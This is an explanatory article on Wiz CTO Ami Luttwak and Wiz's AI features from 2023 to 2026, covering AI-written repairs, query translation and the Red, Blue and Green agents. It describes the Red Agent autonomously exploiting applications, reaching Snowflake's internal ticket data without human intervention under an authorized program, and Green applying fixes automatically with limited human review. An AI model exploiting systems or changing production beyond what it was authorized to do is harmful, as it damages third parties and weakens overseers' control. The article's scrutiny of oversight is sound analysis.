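# Ami Luttwak on AI for cloud defenders and the building of AI into Wiz, 2023 to 2026

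## Luttwak, Wiz and the first AI features, 2023–2024

Ami Luttwak is co-founder and chief technology officer of Wiz, which sells security software for the cloud, the rented computers and storage on which many businesses run their systems. He argues that security teams need AI to keep pace with attackers who use it too, and Wiz sells tools built on that idea. Luttwak was a team leader and architect in the Israeli Intelligence Corps, according to *Ami Luttwak*, a profile by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He met Assaf Rappaport, now Wiz's chief executive, in the army around 2001, according to *Catching up with Wiz* (2023) by Index Ventures, a Wiz investor. They later co-founded Adallom, a startup that secured companies' use of cloud applications, with Luttwak as chief technology officer. Microsoft bought Adallom in July 2015, and Luttwak became chief technology officer of Microsoft's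 Cloud Security Group. In December 2019 Rappaport announced that he was leaving to start another company, and Luttwak went with him. Luttwak said in April 2023 that the founders wanted "to try to disrupt an existing market," according to Contrary Research. Wiz began in January 2020 and has belonged to Google since March 2026. Luttwak also heads Wiz Research, the team that found ChaosDB, a set of flaws that left thousands of Microsoft customers' databases open to outsiders.

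### From separate findings to attack paths

Cloud security teams usually get plenty of warnings. An engineer can start hundreds of machines with one script, and each machine brings its own software, network rules and permissions, any of which may be faulty. A company with 5,000 machines and an average of 20 known flaws on each has 100,000 findings before anyone checks who can log in or where the sensitive files are. Staff numbers don't grow that fast. Wiz wrote in *How to leverage AI-powered security in your organization* that companies "can't hire their way out of this." Alon Haimovich, who runs Microsoft's Israeli business, spoke in April 2024 of a shortage of more than three million security specialists, according to CTech's *Microsoft Israel GM*. The problem is real, although both companies sell software to people who have it.

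Most of those 100,000 findings can wait. A serious flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach is less urgent than the same flaw on a public web server. According to *Reimagining cloud security using Amazon Neptune graph database with Wiz*, a customer case study from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), traditional tools miss this difference because they store vulnerabilities, network exposure and identities separately. Someone has to compare the lists to find the urgent flaws, and the lists are too long to compare by hand.

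Wiz's Security Graph is a map of everything in a customer's cloud. Wiz scans the cloud without installing software on each machine and stores what it finds as nodes (a machine, an identity, a storage bucket, a vulnerability) and links between them (this machine has that vulnerability, this identity can open that bucket). AWS, which runs the underlying database, puts the total at hundreds of billions of links across all customers. Wiz searches along these links to find attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses that together let an intruder reach something valuable.

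AWS's *How Wiz is empowering organizations to remediate security risks faster* (2024), which Wiz and AWS employees wrote together, describes one such path, in which a virtual machine is open to the internet, has a vulnerability, holds administrator permissions and can reach sensitive data. Separate tools would list these four conditions separately. Wiz combines them into a single alert, which it calls an Issue, and puts it near the top of the queue.

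A good part of triage, deciding which findings are real and urgent, was database work that needed no generative AI. It depends on a complete map, because if a scan misses one permission, the chain has a gap and the machine is no longer ranked above the other 99,999 findings.

### Repair steps written by a model

Once a security team knows which attack path matters most, someone still has to work out the fix. Wiz's rival Orca Security used a language model for this before Wiz did. Orca built in ChatGPT in January 2023 and announced that May that it could generate repair instructions with OpenAI's GPT-4 (Orca Security, 2023). Wiz's own AI announcement that year was about protecting AI systems that customers were building or that their staff had adopted without telling anyone, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023).

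Wiz began giving customers AI-written repair steps in early 2024. A list of Wiz's posts as of 20 April 2024 includes the version built on OpenAI's models, then the one built on Amazon Bedrock, but not version 2.0. When Wiz later announced 2.0, it wrote that the original had come out "earlier this year," so all three versions date from 2024.

The original ran on OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wiz sent the model a description of an attack path, and the model returned steps for the user to copy and paste. These could be terminal commands, code for tools such as Terraform (which builds cloud resources from text files), or directions for the cloud provider's web console.

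How much the description contained is less clear. At launch, Wiz said it sent all the context in its attack path analysis, from network exposure to secrets and malware. Months later, Wiz's *Introducing the next generation of AI-powered remediation* described the same prompt as holding "generic information" about the issue and the affected resource. Wiz had an interest in both descriptions, because it was promoting the feature in the first and its replacement in the second.

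The model changed nothing in the customer's cloud. A person had to decide whether the steps made sense, run them, and check that the weakness was gone. This takes work because a command that narrows a permission can also stop a billing job that depended on it, and a fix made in the web console may disappear at the next deployment if the company's Terraform files still describe the old arrangement. Wiz advised that a human should review any AI-generated content in case it introduced new risks.

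The customer testimonial Wiz chose for the Bedrock version is more casual. In it, Rohit Kohli, deputy security chief at the services firm Genpact, said that security staff and developers could "simply copy-paste" the steps. Both statements can be true of an easy fix. But a developer with no security training is poorly placed to review a hard one, and Wiz hoped such developers would be among the feature's users.

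Bedrock is an Amazon service that offers models from several companies through one interface, so Wiz could choose among them. The steps came back in the same formats as before, and the user's job stayed the same. The joint post on AWS, dated 11 June 2024, gives the fullest account of how the system works. One Wiz service receives the customer's request, collects the context of the alert and removes personally identifiable information. A second service, which has permission to do very little else, sends what remains to Bedrock. Wiz then formats the reply for its own portal. The whole sequence can run in a particular Amazon region if a customer's compliance rules require it.

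Wiz can redact names and email addresses, but it has to leave in a description of the weakness so that the model can write the repair. A customer who presses the button is therefore trusting Wiz and the model's host with a short description of how to break in.

Version 2.0 dealt with a different shortcoming. An attack path has several links, and cutting any one of them breaks it, so "fix this" has more than one right answer. Wiz gave the example of a machine open to the internet, with a flaw for which a working exploit exists, that can reach a storage bucket holding training data for an AI model. The user could:

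- patch the flaw, or remove the affected software
- narrow the machine's permissions so that it can no longer reach the training data
- close off network access, at a chosen point on the route from the internet
- reduce or remove the rights of an over-powerful service account

Wiz suggested strategies from a knowledge base that Luttwak's research team had written, and the user picked one. The prompt then combined the details of the Issue with the researchers' instructions for that strategy. A good deal of the expertise therefore came from the researchers.

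The customer still chose the strategy. Closing the network route may be quick, but it leaves the flaw in place for an intruder who is already inside, and it isn't an option if the machine has to be public for the company's own customers. Patching removes the flaw but may require a restart at a bad time. Wiz wrote that the added context "dramatically improves" the model's answers, but gave no comparison to show by how much.

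### Asking the graph a question in plain words

The Security Graph has its own query language, in which even a simple request such as "virtual machines with unencrypted disks" becomes a block of structured code. With natural-language queries, a user types the request in ordinary words and software writes the code. *AskAI*, Wiz's engineering account, describes a system running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The model had not learned Wiz's private query language in training, so each prompt had to include an explanation of the relevant parts.

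In outline, software converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this with the embeddings of stored example questions, each paired with a correct query, and retrieves the closest. From those examples it gathers the types of node involved, their properties, the values each property may take and the links that can join the nodes. It puts all of this into the prompt, and the model writes the query.

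A poor choice of examples at the start spoils everything after it. Wiz gave the case of a user looking for an internet-exposed virtual machine that holds both sensitive data and an AI model. The five nearest examples were nearly all about exposed machines and sensitive data, and none mentioned an AI model, so the prompt lacked the vocabulary for half of the question. Wiz's remedy was a standard technique, maximal marginal relevance, which picks examples one at a time and marks down any that resemble those already picked. In its usual form a candidate example *e* gets the score

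λ · sim(*e*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*e*, *s*)

where *q* is the user's question, *s* ranges over the examples chosen so far, sim measures similarity, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. With this in place the retrieved set included an example called "Hosted AI Models."

The following example translates in full the question "Which internet-facing machines have a critical flaw and can read customer data?", using simplified names instead of Wiz's syntax.

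| Words in the question | Nodes and links | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| internet-facing machines | virtual machine | reachable from the internet |
| have a critical flaw | virtual machine → *has* → vulnerability | severity is critical |
| can read | virtual machine → *acts as* → identity → *can read* → data store | permission includes reading |
| customer data | data store → *contains* → data finding | type is customer data |

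The query returns only machines that meet every condition at once.

Suppose the company has exactly one such machine. It sits behind a load balancer, a service that receives outside traffic and passes it on, and it reads customer records from a separate storage bucket. A correct query returns that machine. But if the model interprets "can read customer data" as "has customer data on its own disk," the query runs without an error and returns nothing. The same happens if it interprets "internet-facing" as "has a public address," because the public address belongs to the load balancer. Either way, the user sees an empty list and wrongly concludes that no such machine exists, so the risk remains.

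Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. If the model drops the severity filter, the user gets many extra machines and soon notices that something is wrong, whereas an empty list gives no reason to check again. Reading the generated query would reveal the mistake, but the people who can read it needed the translation least. A user who can't read it could first ask a shorter question (which internet-facing machines have a critical flaw?) and then check what each machine on the list can reach. That would catch the mistake about the disk, but not the one about the address.

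Wiz tested an early version of the translation feature on 200 questions with known correct queries and got 80% right, counting exact matches and those that passed a manual review. Wiz did not say how many of the roughly 40 failures were broken queries, which a user would notice, and how many ran but answered a different question. Only the second kind can produce a false all-clear, so the 80% figure does not measure how often customers would get one.

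Real use was harder than the test. Customers phrased things differently from the examples in Wiz's demonstration database and asked about other topics. Some pasted in a bare account identifier and expected the software to work out what it was. Better prompts helped only slightly. Wiz then grouped anonymized customer requests into about 150 topics and wrote more examples for the topics that had too few, some by hand and some with a model's help. It reported a "substantial boost in accuracy" based on user feedback and experts' spot checks. The only accuracy figure it gave, 80%, comes from the earlier, easier test.

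Wiz has also written documents to explain these features to customers. *When AI Becomes the Heart of Security*, a later Wiz post, names two of them, "Generative AI Principles" and "How Ask AI Works," which it says set out the aim and logic of each feature. In the post, Wiz also promises to explain every recommendation by showing which data points it connected and why they matter. Wiz had already committed at the Azure launch to sending outside AI providers only the minimum customer data necessary. Showing the reasoning is sensible when there are findings, but it helps much less when a query returns an empty list, because there is no finding to explain and customers can inspect only the query.

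Luttwak expects this way of working to spread. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Konrad that AI might make Wiz's carefully designed graph interface largely irrelevant within a year or two (Konrad, 2025, *Exclusive Interview*). If he is right, fewer users will look at the graph, where they might have spotted the missing machine.

### "10 times more effective"

Luttwak made his best-known claim of this period on a panel at AIsrael, a conference that Microsoft and the newspaper Calcalist held in Israel. The panel appears to have taken place in the second week of April 2024, at about the time Wiz was releasing its Bedrock version. The first stories in *AISRAEL 2024* (2024), a list from Calcalist's English-language site, CTech, date from 14 April, and one of them places the event in the previous week.

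The moderator asked whether AI could change Wiz's position as a leader in cloud security. Luttwak replied that AI "can make defenders 10 times more effective" and that new technology also "introduces new risks," as quoted in CTech's *The IDF needs to change its defense concepts*. He saw Wiz's task as helping security teams "speak the language of AI." Talya Gazit, a former head of the Israeli military's computing unit, said that AI tools are themselves open to attack, for instance through corrupted training data, and that organizations were adopting AI for protection much more slowly than for other purposes.

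In the reported exchange, Luttwak offered no measurement for the tenfold figure and didn't say whether "effective" meant alerts handled, fixes made or breaches avoided. The claim is best read as a forecast from someone with a product to sell. The one number he did support was for AI adoption. In a separate interview at the conference, published as CTech's *Wiz CTO* (2024), he cited Wiz's own analysis showing that more than 70% of cloud environments already used AI services. That figure mostly shows how much new technology security teams had to protect.

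Two months later, the joint post on AWS reported that AI-written repair steps saved security teams 40% of the time they spend investigating complex risks. This was the nearest thing to a measured benefit, but the post did not say how many teams were involved, how their time was measured or what they were doing before. The later case study from AWS repeats the figure without explaining the method.

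Even if the 40% figure is accurate, a team that spends 40% less time on each investigation can complete only about 1.7 times as many in the same hours. Completing ten times as many would require a 90% cut. Investigation is also only one part of a repair. In its announcements, Wiz promises to improve mean time to remediation, the average time from finding a weakness to fixing it, and much of that time can be spent waiting for an owner, an approval or a maintenance window. If investigation took a quarter of the total time, cutting it by 40% would shorten the total by 10%. None of Wiz's three announcements gives a repair time from before or after a customer switched the feature on.

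## 2025: security at the speed of AI-written software, and the first agents

In a 2025 interview with Business Insider, Luttwak argued that whoever builds a piece of software should also be the one to repair it. Vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want and an AI writes the code, had made it possible to build an app in an hour. Luttwak also said there were "hundreds of developers for every one security person," according to The American Bazaar, which reported the interview. Security used to work "like a building inspector," and anyone who wanted to build something went to the security team to be told how. Luttwak said that engineers under pressure to move fast now put security off.

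Luttwak's answer was self-service security, which Wiz would make as intuitive as an iPhone so that any developer could handle it. The developer would then be responsible for the result. "If you build it, you have to own it," he said, adding that nothing else would scale.

### Eight minutes per developer

Suppose a company has 300 developers for each security person, and a proper review of an app takes two hours. In a 40-hour week, the security person can review 20 apps. If every developer finishes one app a week, that is 20 out of 300. If vibe coding raises output to one app per developer per working day, the total rises to 1,500 a week, and a second reviewer would bring the number reviewed to 40.

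Luttwak is therefore right that a central team can't inspect everything, although in this example it couldn't before vibe coding either. AI widens the gap because it speeds up writing code more than checking it. Fortune's *In the age of vibe coding trust is the real bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about code in general and adds that small errors compound quickly in companies that make millions of code changes a year.

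This doesn't mean the builder has to own the risk. If 1% of those 1,500 apps handle customer data, there are 15 to review, which takes 30 hours and fits into the week. The company would need to identify those 15, but Wiz already sells a product for that kind of triage. The company could also give everyone a template with a secure login built in, or block any app that fails an automatic test.

*The VibeSec Reckoning*, an essay on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes suggestions from gates. A suggestion is written guidance that can steer a coding agent before it acts, but the agent may not follow it. A gate is a fixed test that runs on the finished code and gives the same answer every time, whether there are 20 apps or 1,500. The essay applies this distinction to marketing staff who build with AI as well as to engineers. However, gates catch only the faults that somebody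 has written a test for.

Luttwak's iPhone comparison was about ease of use, but it fits gates better than ownership. iPhone owners are fairly safe without knowing much about security because Apple reviews the apps in its store, with a lot of automation, and limits what each one can do.

### What a builder can't see

Many of the new builders have never worked as developers. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, writes in *Vibe Coding and the AI Security Governance Gap* that almost anyone can now make production-ready applications. Luttwak said in September 2025 that Wiz's own tests had found that insecure authentication, the part of an app that checks who a user is, was a common problem in vibe-coded software. "Vibe coding agents do what you say," he said in TechCrunch's *Wiz chief technologist Ami Luttwak on how AI is transforming cyberattacks*, and they won't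 choose the most secure design unless told to. A builder with no development experience may not know to ask for that, and sees nothing wrong because an app with a weak login still works. Making that person the owner doesn't supply the missing knowledge, but a tool might, which is the strongest case for what Wiz sells.

Some security flaws are in the platform itself, where the people building apps on it cannot fix them. In July 2025 Wiz researchers found such flaws in the authentication of Base44, a platform for building apps by prompt. Anyone who had an app's identifier, which was visible in its web address, could potentially get into the app even if it was private. Wiz's *From Prompts to Production* warns that a gap in a platform's templates or generated code reappears in every app built on it.

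Other risks arise from the way apps interact. For example, one employee might build a public feedback form that runs under a shared service account. A month later, a colleague might give the same account access to customer records for a sales report. Neither app looks alarming on its own, but together they form an attack path from the internet to the customer data. Each builder is responsible only for their own app, so someone with a view of the whole cloud has to find the path and decide which app should change.

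Self-service also removes the security team's check on developers' decisions. The developer who told the security team "I'll deal with it later" now decides how long to wait, and customers suffer much of the harm if that goes wrong. It seems sensible to make developers responsible for making repairs, since they know the code. Letting them decide alone which risks the company will accept is a much bigger step, and the staffing ratio doesn't justify it.

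### From answers to investigations

To own their security, builders need to learn quickly what is wrong and what to do about it. In his July 2025 interview with Konrad, Luttwak said the pressure was on him, because many companies depended on Wiz and could hardly speed up with AI unless he gave them the means. In November 2025, at its first user conference, Wiz introduced two agents, AI systems that take several steps and use tools to finish a task. Its earlier AI features had handled one request at a time, such as writing repair steps or translating a question into a query.

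The Issues Agent starts from an Issue, Wiz's combined alert for a chain of weaknesses. As Wiz described it at launch, a user selects "Investigate" and the agent uses the Security Graph to connect the findings with the affected resources and their likely owners. It compares possible repairs, then recommends one and who should make it. The user can then look at what depends on the resource, confirm the owner or preview the order of the steps. The agent took over a choice that Wiz's 2024 remediation tool had left to the user, who picked the strategy from a list.

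In Wiz's example, the result is a suggested pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The development team receives a link in Slack, and a developer decides whether to accept or reject the change. That developer needs to know what criteria the agent used to choose the "most efficient" fix, because the fix with the fewest steps may not last, and Wiz did not define the term.

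Wiz also wrote at the time that agents of this kind could "initiate actions when appropriate," without saying which actions. Wiz's *Implementing Generative AI for Cybersecurity* is stricter and tells companies never to let AI apply a fix in production without explicit approval. The two statements are consistent if the agents' actions are limited to opening tickets and pull requests.

The SecOps Agent, which Wiz later renamed the Blue Agent, investigates possible attacks in progress for the security operations center (SOC), the staff who watch for intruders. It starts automatically when there is a new or updated "Threat," Wiz's term for a detection of suspicious activity. The agent reads the detection, the timeline and the identities and machines involved, then fetches related material from Wiz, including past detections, cloud events and known weaknesses. It chooses each step based on what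 it has found so far and on a knowledge base of investigation methods that Wiz's incident responders maintain. It then gives a verdict, such as "malicious," "security test" or "planned action," with a confidence level and a summary of the investigation.

Wiz's *Empower and Accelerate Your SOC with the Blue Agent* describes a hypothetical case. A threat appears at 8:00, the agent delivers a verdict of "planned action" at 8:05, and by 8:10 an analyst has checked the logic and agreed, which Wiz says saves hours. In those five minutes the analyst can read a summary and open a few of the events behind it, but may not have time to ask the colleague who supposedly planned the action, which would be the better check.

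A product marketing manager showed a fuller case in a Wiz demonstration. Wiz had detected a program running in memory without a file on disk, inside a container (a self-contained package of software) that was vulnerable on purpose. The agent:

1. identified the container as a server with suspicious activity
2. found signs of a break-in shortly before the program ran
3. examined the forensic evidence and found a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider a command line on the machine
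4. returned the verdict "malicious," with high confidence

Viewers could trace each step to its evidence, and the agent's summary distinguished the incident from earlier planned tests in the same environment. But the presenter said that Wiz's demo team regularly tries to fool the agent, and never said who had launched this attack. Viewers could see the reverse shell but couldn't judge whether an intruder or one of the presenter's colleagues had put it there.

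In a second case, a machine had looked up an internet address associated with cryptocurrency mining, and the agent concluded that this was a security test because it had found similar alerts elsewhere and forensic signs of authorized testing. The presenter noted that a fixed rule for this would be hard to write, which is a fair argument for using an agent. But an intruder would want the same verdict. Mistaking an attack for a test can close the case with the attacker still inside, which is worse than a false alarm that takes up some of an analyst's time.

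### Mika and the door to other tools

Wiz kept its assistant, Mika, to answer questions in plain language, such as which new services a company deployed this week and which carry the most risk. Mika uses much the same technology as the SecOps Agent, according to the demonstration, but runs only when a user asks a question.

Customers could also connect their own AI tools to Wiz. Earlier in 2025, Wiz had released a preview of a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. It let a developer working in a code editor ask for the critical issues in production, open the faulty file, write a fix and submit it without visiting Wiz's website. By 2026, Wiz had made the server generally available, and outside AI tools could use the analyses from Wiz's agents as well as the graph.

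Answers from Wiz pass to whatever AI application the customer has connected, which creates a privacy risk. Wiz advises customers to check how that application handles data and whether it uses the data for training.

### Three conditions for trust

Alongside the agents, Wiz published three conditions for trustworthy AI in security: good data, visible reasoning and useful action. The statement is in the company's name, not Luttwak's.

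The data condition has some support from outside Wiz. Elastic, which sells security software, raised the share of correct AI verdicts in its own operations center from 60% to 92% by giving its agents more context, without changing models. The added context included the investigation guide for each detection rule and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Wiz is sure enough of its own data that it wrote it would build the graph "exactly the same way" today. Luttwak's doubts that summer don't contradict this, because they were about the graph's interface.

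A customer can partly check the data by taking 50 machines from its cloud bill and seeing whether all of them appear in the graph with the right permissions and owners. This won't reveal systems that neither the customer nor Wiz knows about, and vibe coding produces many new ones.

Visible reasoning is easier to inspect because analysts can open the events the agent relied on and see whether they support the verdict. Omissions are harder to notice, since an investigation that never examined the stolen password may still read well.

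Useful action is the condition customers can test best, because they can count its results. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* describes one measure Google uses for its own triage agent, "verdict alignment," which is how often the agent and a human analyst agree. For a fair comparison, the analyst should investigate before seeing the agent's verdict, whereas in Wiz's 8:05 to 8:10 routine the analyst sees the verdict first.

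One Wiz customer did something close to this. In Wiz's *New AI Operating Model for Security*, a page of testimonials, Jacob Barnes of the biotech company Owkin said his team had kept investigating manually alongside the agents and reached the same conclusion "10 out of 10 times." If he meant ten actual cases, the result is encouraging, but the sample is small. An agent that disagreed with the analysts in one case out of five, on average, would still match them in all ten about 11% of the time.

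Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with ten real attacks, software that called everything harmless would be right 99% of the time. Customers should stage their own attacks and count how many the agent dismisses. Wiz published no such figure at launch, and it mattered more as customers began to rely on the agent's verdicts. Atman Trivedi of the consulting firm ZS Associates said on the same page that his team lets the agent close some low-severity alerts and reviews them together at the end of each shift, so a person may not check an alert until up to a whole shift after the agent closes it.

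### The sale to Google

While Wiz was building these agents, it was waiting for Google to acquire it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had first emailed Rappaport in March 2024 and got no reply for months, according to Fortune. The companies agreed on a price of $32 billion in March 2025. Thomas Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, announced in *Welcoming Wiz to Google Cloud* on 11 March 2026 that the deal had closed. He said Wiz would use Google's Gemini models and continue to work on rival clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

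Luttwak said AI was part of the reason for selling Wiz to Google. At a conference in June 2026, he said that taking Wiz to the next level had meant teaming up with Google to get access to "the most amazing AI minds in the world," as quoted in Globes' *Wiz cofounder*. He gave this explanation after the sale, and the price, roughly 43 times Wiz's annual recurring revenue, must also have been a reason. He also said the access was "proving itself." The first two agents are weak evidence for that, since Wiz had introduced both four months before Google took over.

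## 2026: agents that attack, investigate and repair

In March 2026, the month its sale to Google closed, Wiz announced three agents at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show. The Red Agent attacks a customer's own applications to prove which weaknesses an outsider could use. The Blue Agent, which began in 2025 as the SecOps Agent, investigates alerts. The Green Agent finds the root cause of a weakness and plans the repair, much as the earlier Issues Agent did. According to Wiz, the Blue Agent was generally available by late April and the other two were in public preview. Wiz also introduced Workflows, a drag-and-drop tool that lets customers set when the agents act and which steps a person has to approve.

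### Red tries the attack

The Security Graph infers attack paths from scans without testing them. Scanners are also poor at finding mistakes in a company's own code, because what they recognize is known flaws in common software. An app may contain no known flaw and still let one customer read another's invoices because it never checks who an invoice belongs to before sending it.

Red looks for mistakes of this kind from the outside. As Wiz (2026) described it at launch, Red lists the web applications and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) that a customer exposes to the internet, including forgotten test services. It works out what each one is for, tries to misuse it, and chooses its next attempt based on the response. When an attempt succeeds, Red records the proof. Findings rated high or critical become Issues, and the graph adds the systems behind the application, such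 as a database that the machine running it can reach.

The effort Red needs varies a lot. In one of Wiz's launch examples, Red needed only a single five-minute scan to obtain the member list of a private online community without logging in. A case in Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* took three scans and 96 rounds of trial and error.

The customer decides whether to switch Red on. When Wiz made the agent generally available, it explained that Red then takes its targets from Wiz's inventory of the customer's cloud, so nobody has to list them in advance. If Red finds a leaked key to an outside service, it also contacts that service to check whether the key works and what it opens. Enabling this therefore means agreeing to some activity on other companies' systems.

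Wiz calls Red's testing safe, but Red can still access private data. In another launch example, it extracted real names and addresses through a chatbot that was never meant to be public. A hospital considering Red would want to know what the agent copies as proof and how long Wiz keeps it.

The best-documented case involves a second company, the data platform Snowflake. Nagli (2026) reported in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* that Red, working through Snowflake's program for outside researchers, had found a critical flaw in one of the company's public code repositories. The flaw appeared on 18 June 2026. Wiz reported it on 23 June, and Snowflake fixed it that day and confirmed from its logs that only Wiz had exploited it. By then Red had reached data in Snowflake's internal ticket system. Wiz said it later deleted that data.

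Nagli wrote that Red did all this "without human intervention." A month later, *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) listed the same case among findings that Wiz's researchers had validated. Both accounts can be true if Red got in by itself and people checked its work afterwards.

Scan for Good is an initiative to find and fix exposed systems at hospitals, public services and nonprofits. Its announcement is one of the few accounts of Red published under Luttwak's name. Wiz uses Red for the initiative only where it has authorization. In one case, an administrator key on a public web server gave access to 8.8 million files in a national archive. In another, a leaked database would have let an outsider control a rail operator's routes and schedules. Luttwak and Nagli wrote that the initiative had led to fixes for hundreds of exposures, which is a more useful figure than the number found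 because finding an exposure doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed.

### What the Red figures count

Wiz has published several easily confused sets of numbers for Red. The May figures below come from the website Claw Times, which relayed a Wiz post of 8 May. The rest come from Wiz's own posts.

| Source and date | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz, March 2026 | "past months" of early testing | hundreds of critical risks |
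| Claw Times, May 2026 | each week | more than 150,000 web applications and APIs scanned; more than 3,000 high or critical flaws |
| Wiz, before general release | one month | about 1,000 environments; more than 17,000 unique findings, of which more than 5,500 were high or critical |
| Wiz, by late July 2026 | the preview | more than 10,000 critical risks that an outsider could exploit without logging in |
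| Wiz, by late July 2026 | the busiest day | 350,000 assets scanned |
| Luttwak and Nagli, September 2026 | not stated | "thousands" of high and critical exposures |

The largest numbers in the table don't measure the same thing, because an environment may contain many applications and an application may have many findings. Wiz did not define an "asset" in the July announcement, so the 350,000 assets scanned in a day can't be compared with the 150,000 applications and APIs scanned in a week.

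The weekly and monthly figures look inconsistent. At 3,000 serious flaws a week, Red would find about 13,000 a month, but the monthly count is 5,500. The weekly figure may include a flaw again each week until somebody fixes it, while the monthly figure includes it once. The two periods may also have been quite different.

In the monthly data, broken access control, where an application fails to check who may see or do something, accounted for 54% of the unique findings. That supports Luttwak's 2025 warning about weak authentication in vibe-coded apps, although Wiz did not separate AI-written applications from the rest. In April, Wiz reported finding material security problems in 20% of the real AI-assisted applications it had analyzed.

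Wiz also said in July that 70% of the organizations that enabled Red had discovered a high or critical vulnerability they hadn't known about, and that 35% found their first critical one within an hour. Wiz did not say how many organizations there were, and they may not have been typical, since those that joined a preview may have had particular reasons to worry.

None of these figures shows what Red missed. Emil Vaagland, head of product security at the marketplace company Vend, said Red "finds what humans miss," after it caught flaws that testers and outside bug hunters had not. To check whether Red misses flaws that humans would find, a customer could hide 20 realistic flaws in a test application and count how many Red reports.

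### Blue and the ten agreements

By the time Wiz made Blue generally available, the company had added sub-agents for two kinds of evidence. One examines scripts, programs and other traces that Wiz's sensor collects from a machine at the moment of detection. The other compares an application's behavior with its source code and recent changes.

Suppose a billing service starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. If a developer added a new payment provider that morning, the code will show it, and Blue can conclude that the traffic is legitimate. But an intruder who slipped malicious code into the repository would leave a similar record, so Blue also needs to establish whether the change itself was legitimate.

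There is little customer evidence for these verdicts. The main example is still Owkin's report that its analysts and the agents agreed "10 out of 10 times." In that testimonial for Wiz, Jacob Barnes referred to "the agents" without naming Blue, but Blue is the agent that assesses threats.

Taken literally, ten agreements in ten cases leave a lot of room for disagreement. If the agent and the analysts disagree at a true rate *d*, and the cases are independent, the chance of ten agreements in a row is (1 − *d*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

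*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Owkin's result is compatible with a disagreement rate as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. The team would need 59 agreements in a row to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

A customer who runs Red and Blue together also has to distinguish Red's tests from real attacks. If Red tests an application every day, an intruder who behaves similarly is more likely to be mistaken for Red. Blue would need to check suspicious activity against a log of exactly what Red did and when.

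Human review may not be a lasting fix for such a mistake. Wiz refines Blue's investigation process partly from user feedback, so an analyst who hastily approves a wrong verdict could make the same mistake more likely next time.

### Green and permission to change things

Green investigates the most serious Issues and traces each one through cloud resources, permissions, network routes and code. In an example from Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, a container has a flaw, and Green may recommend correcting the source code before rebuilding the container, since otherwise the flaw would return with the next build. Green then gives a verdict of "Remediate" or "Ignore," with a confidence score, and names the likely owner.

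The repair plan includes warnings for the owner about side effects. If a vulnerable service is open to the internet, Green marks steps that could interrupt it as "Suggested" or "Optional" and includes instructions for restoring it. This is a clear improvement on the copy-and-paste commands of 2024. But a step that interrupts the service, such as closing its public address, may also be what keeps intruders out. A developer who skips everything marked "Optional" could avoid an outage but leave the service open to attack.

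The "Ignore" verdict also needs watching. Green considers how a company handled similar Issues before, including those it ignored. This helps if the team had a good reason to ignore them, such as another safeguard that Wiz couldn't see. But if the team ignored 50 warnings because it was overworked, Green may recommend ignoring the next one too.

At the spring launch, the division of authority was roughly as follows.

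| Agent | What it does alone | What needs a person or a workflow the customer has set up |
|---|---|---|
| Red | selects targets once enabled, tests them and raises Issues | repairing what it finds |
| Blue | investigates new threats and gives verdicts | escalating a case or containing an attack |
| Green | investigates top Issues, suggests an owner and writes a repair plan | assigning the Issue, opening a pull request or changing the cloud |

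The right-hand column covers both actions that a person approves one at a time and actions that the software takes under a rule the customer wrote once. Wiz's launch post for the agents gives examples of both. A workflow can block public access to a storage bucket or patch a machine automatically when Green's confidence is high, but sends the proposed fix to a developer in Slack for approval when it is lower.

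Automatic repair is consistent with Wiz's own advice about explicit approval in production only if approving a rule counts as approving every later fix made under it. CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026) quotes Google's Francis deSouza, who in April described the wider change as a move to an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans."

Confidence alone is a poor test for deciding which fixes to automate. Green could rate a storage bucket as 99% likely to be public and still break a website by closing it, because the bucket holds the site's images. If the scores are accurate, a company that lets Green make 200 automatic fixes a month at 95% confidence should expect about ten mistakes. Wiz hasn't published a comparison of Green's confidence scores with its results. Customers could make their own by requiring approval for every fix at first and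 recording which ones developers reject. They could then automate the fixes that are easy to undo and keep requiring approval for the others.

The Snowflake case is a warning about AI-written repairs. Nagli's August post traced the flaw to a code change co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes security fixes. In a list of posts from late November, Wiz instead said, without mentioning Autofix, that GitHub's Advanced Security had missed the flaw. If the August account is right, an attempt to fix one problem created a critical one that stayed in public code for five days.

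Green's role seems to have grown since the spring. In April, a user could create a pull request from Green's plan with one click. By mid-November, Wiz's homepage, *Protect Everything You Build and Run*, described Green as opening pull requests automatically and executing fixes. A fix applied directly to the cloud takes effect at once, without a pull request that a developer could reject.

Wiz said at launch that some teams had cut their average time to resolve a problem from hours to minutes, but it didn't name them or say how many there were. In a testimonial, Dhouha Melki, a security engineer at the French car marketplace La Centrale, said Green's tickets arrive with the attack path and repair steps filled in, which should save developers some research.

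### Atlas and bugs nobody knew about

Red tests applications while they run. Atlas, which Wiz's research team presented in July 2026, looks for unknown vulnerabilities in source code. Wiz's *Atlas* describes four stages, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose a program opens image files, and each file contains a number for the image's width. The program uses that number without checking it when it copies the image into memory, so a false width could make it write beyond the space it has reserved.

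1. **Map.** Atlas identifies where outside data enters the program and which dangerous operations it can reach. It uses a graph of how the functions call each other and how data moves between them. Here it connects the stated width to the copying step.
2. **Hunt in parallel.** Several agents separately develop and test ideas about how to trigger a weakness. One may suspect the width while another examines the image's color table.
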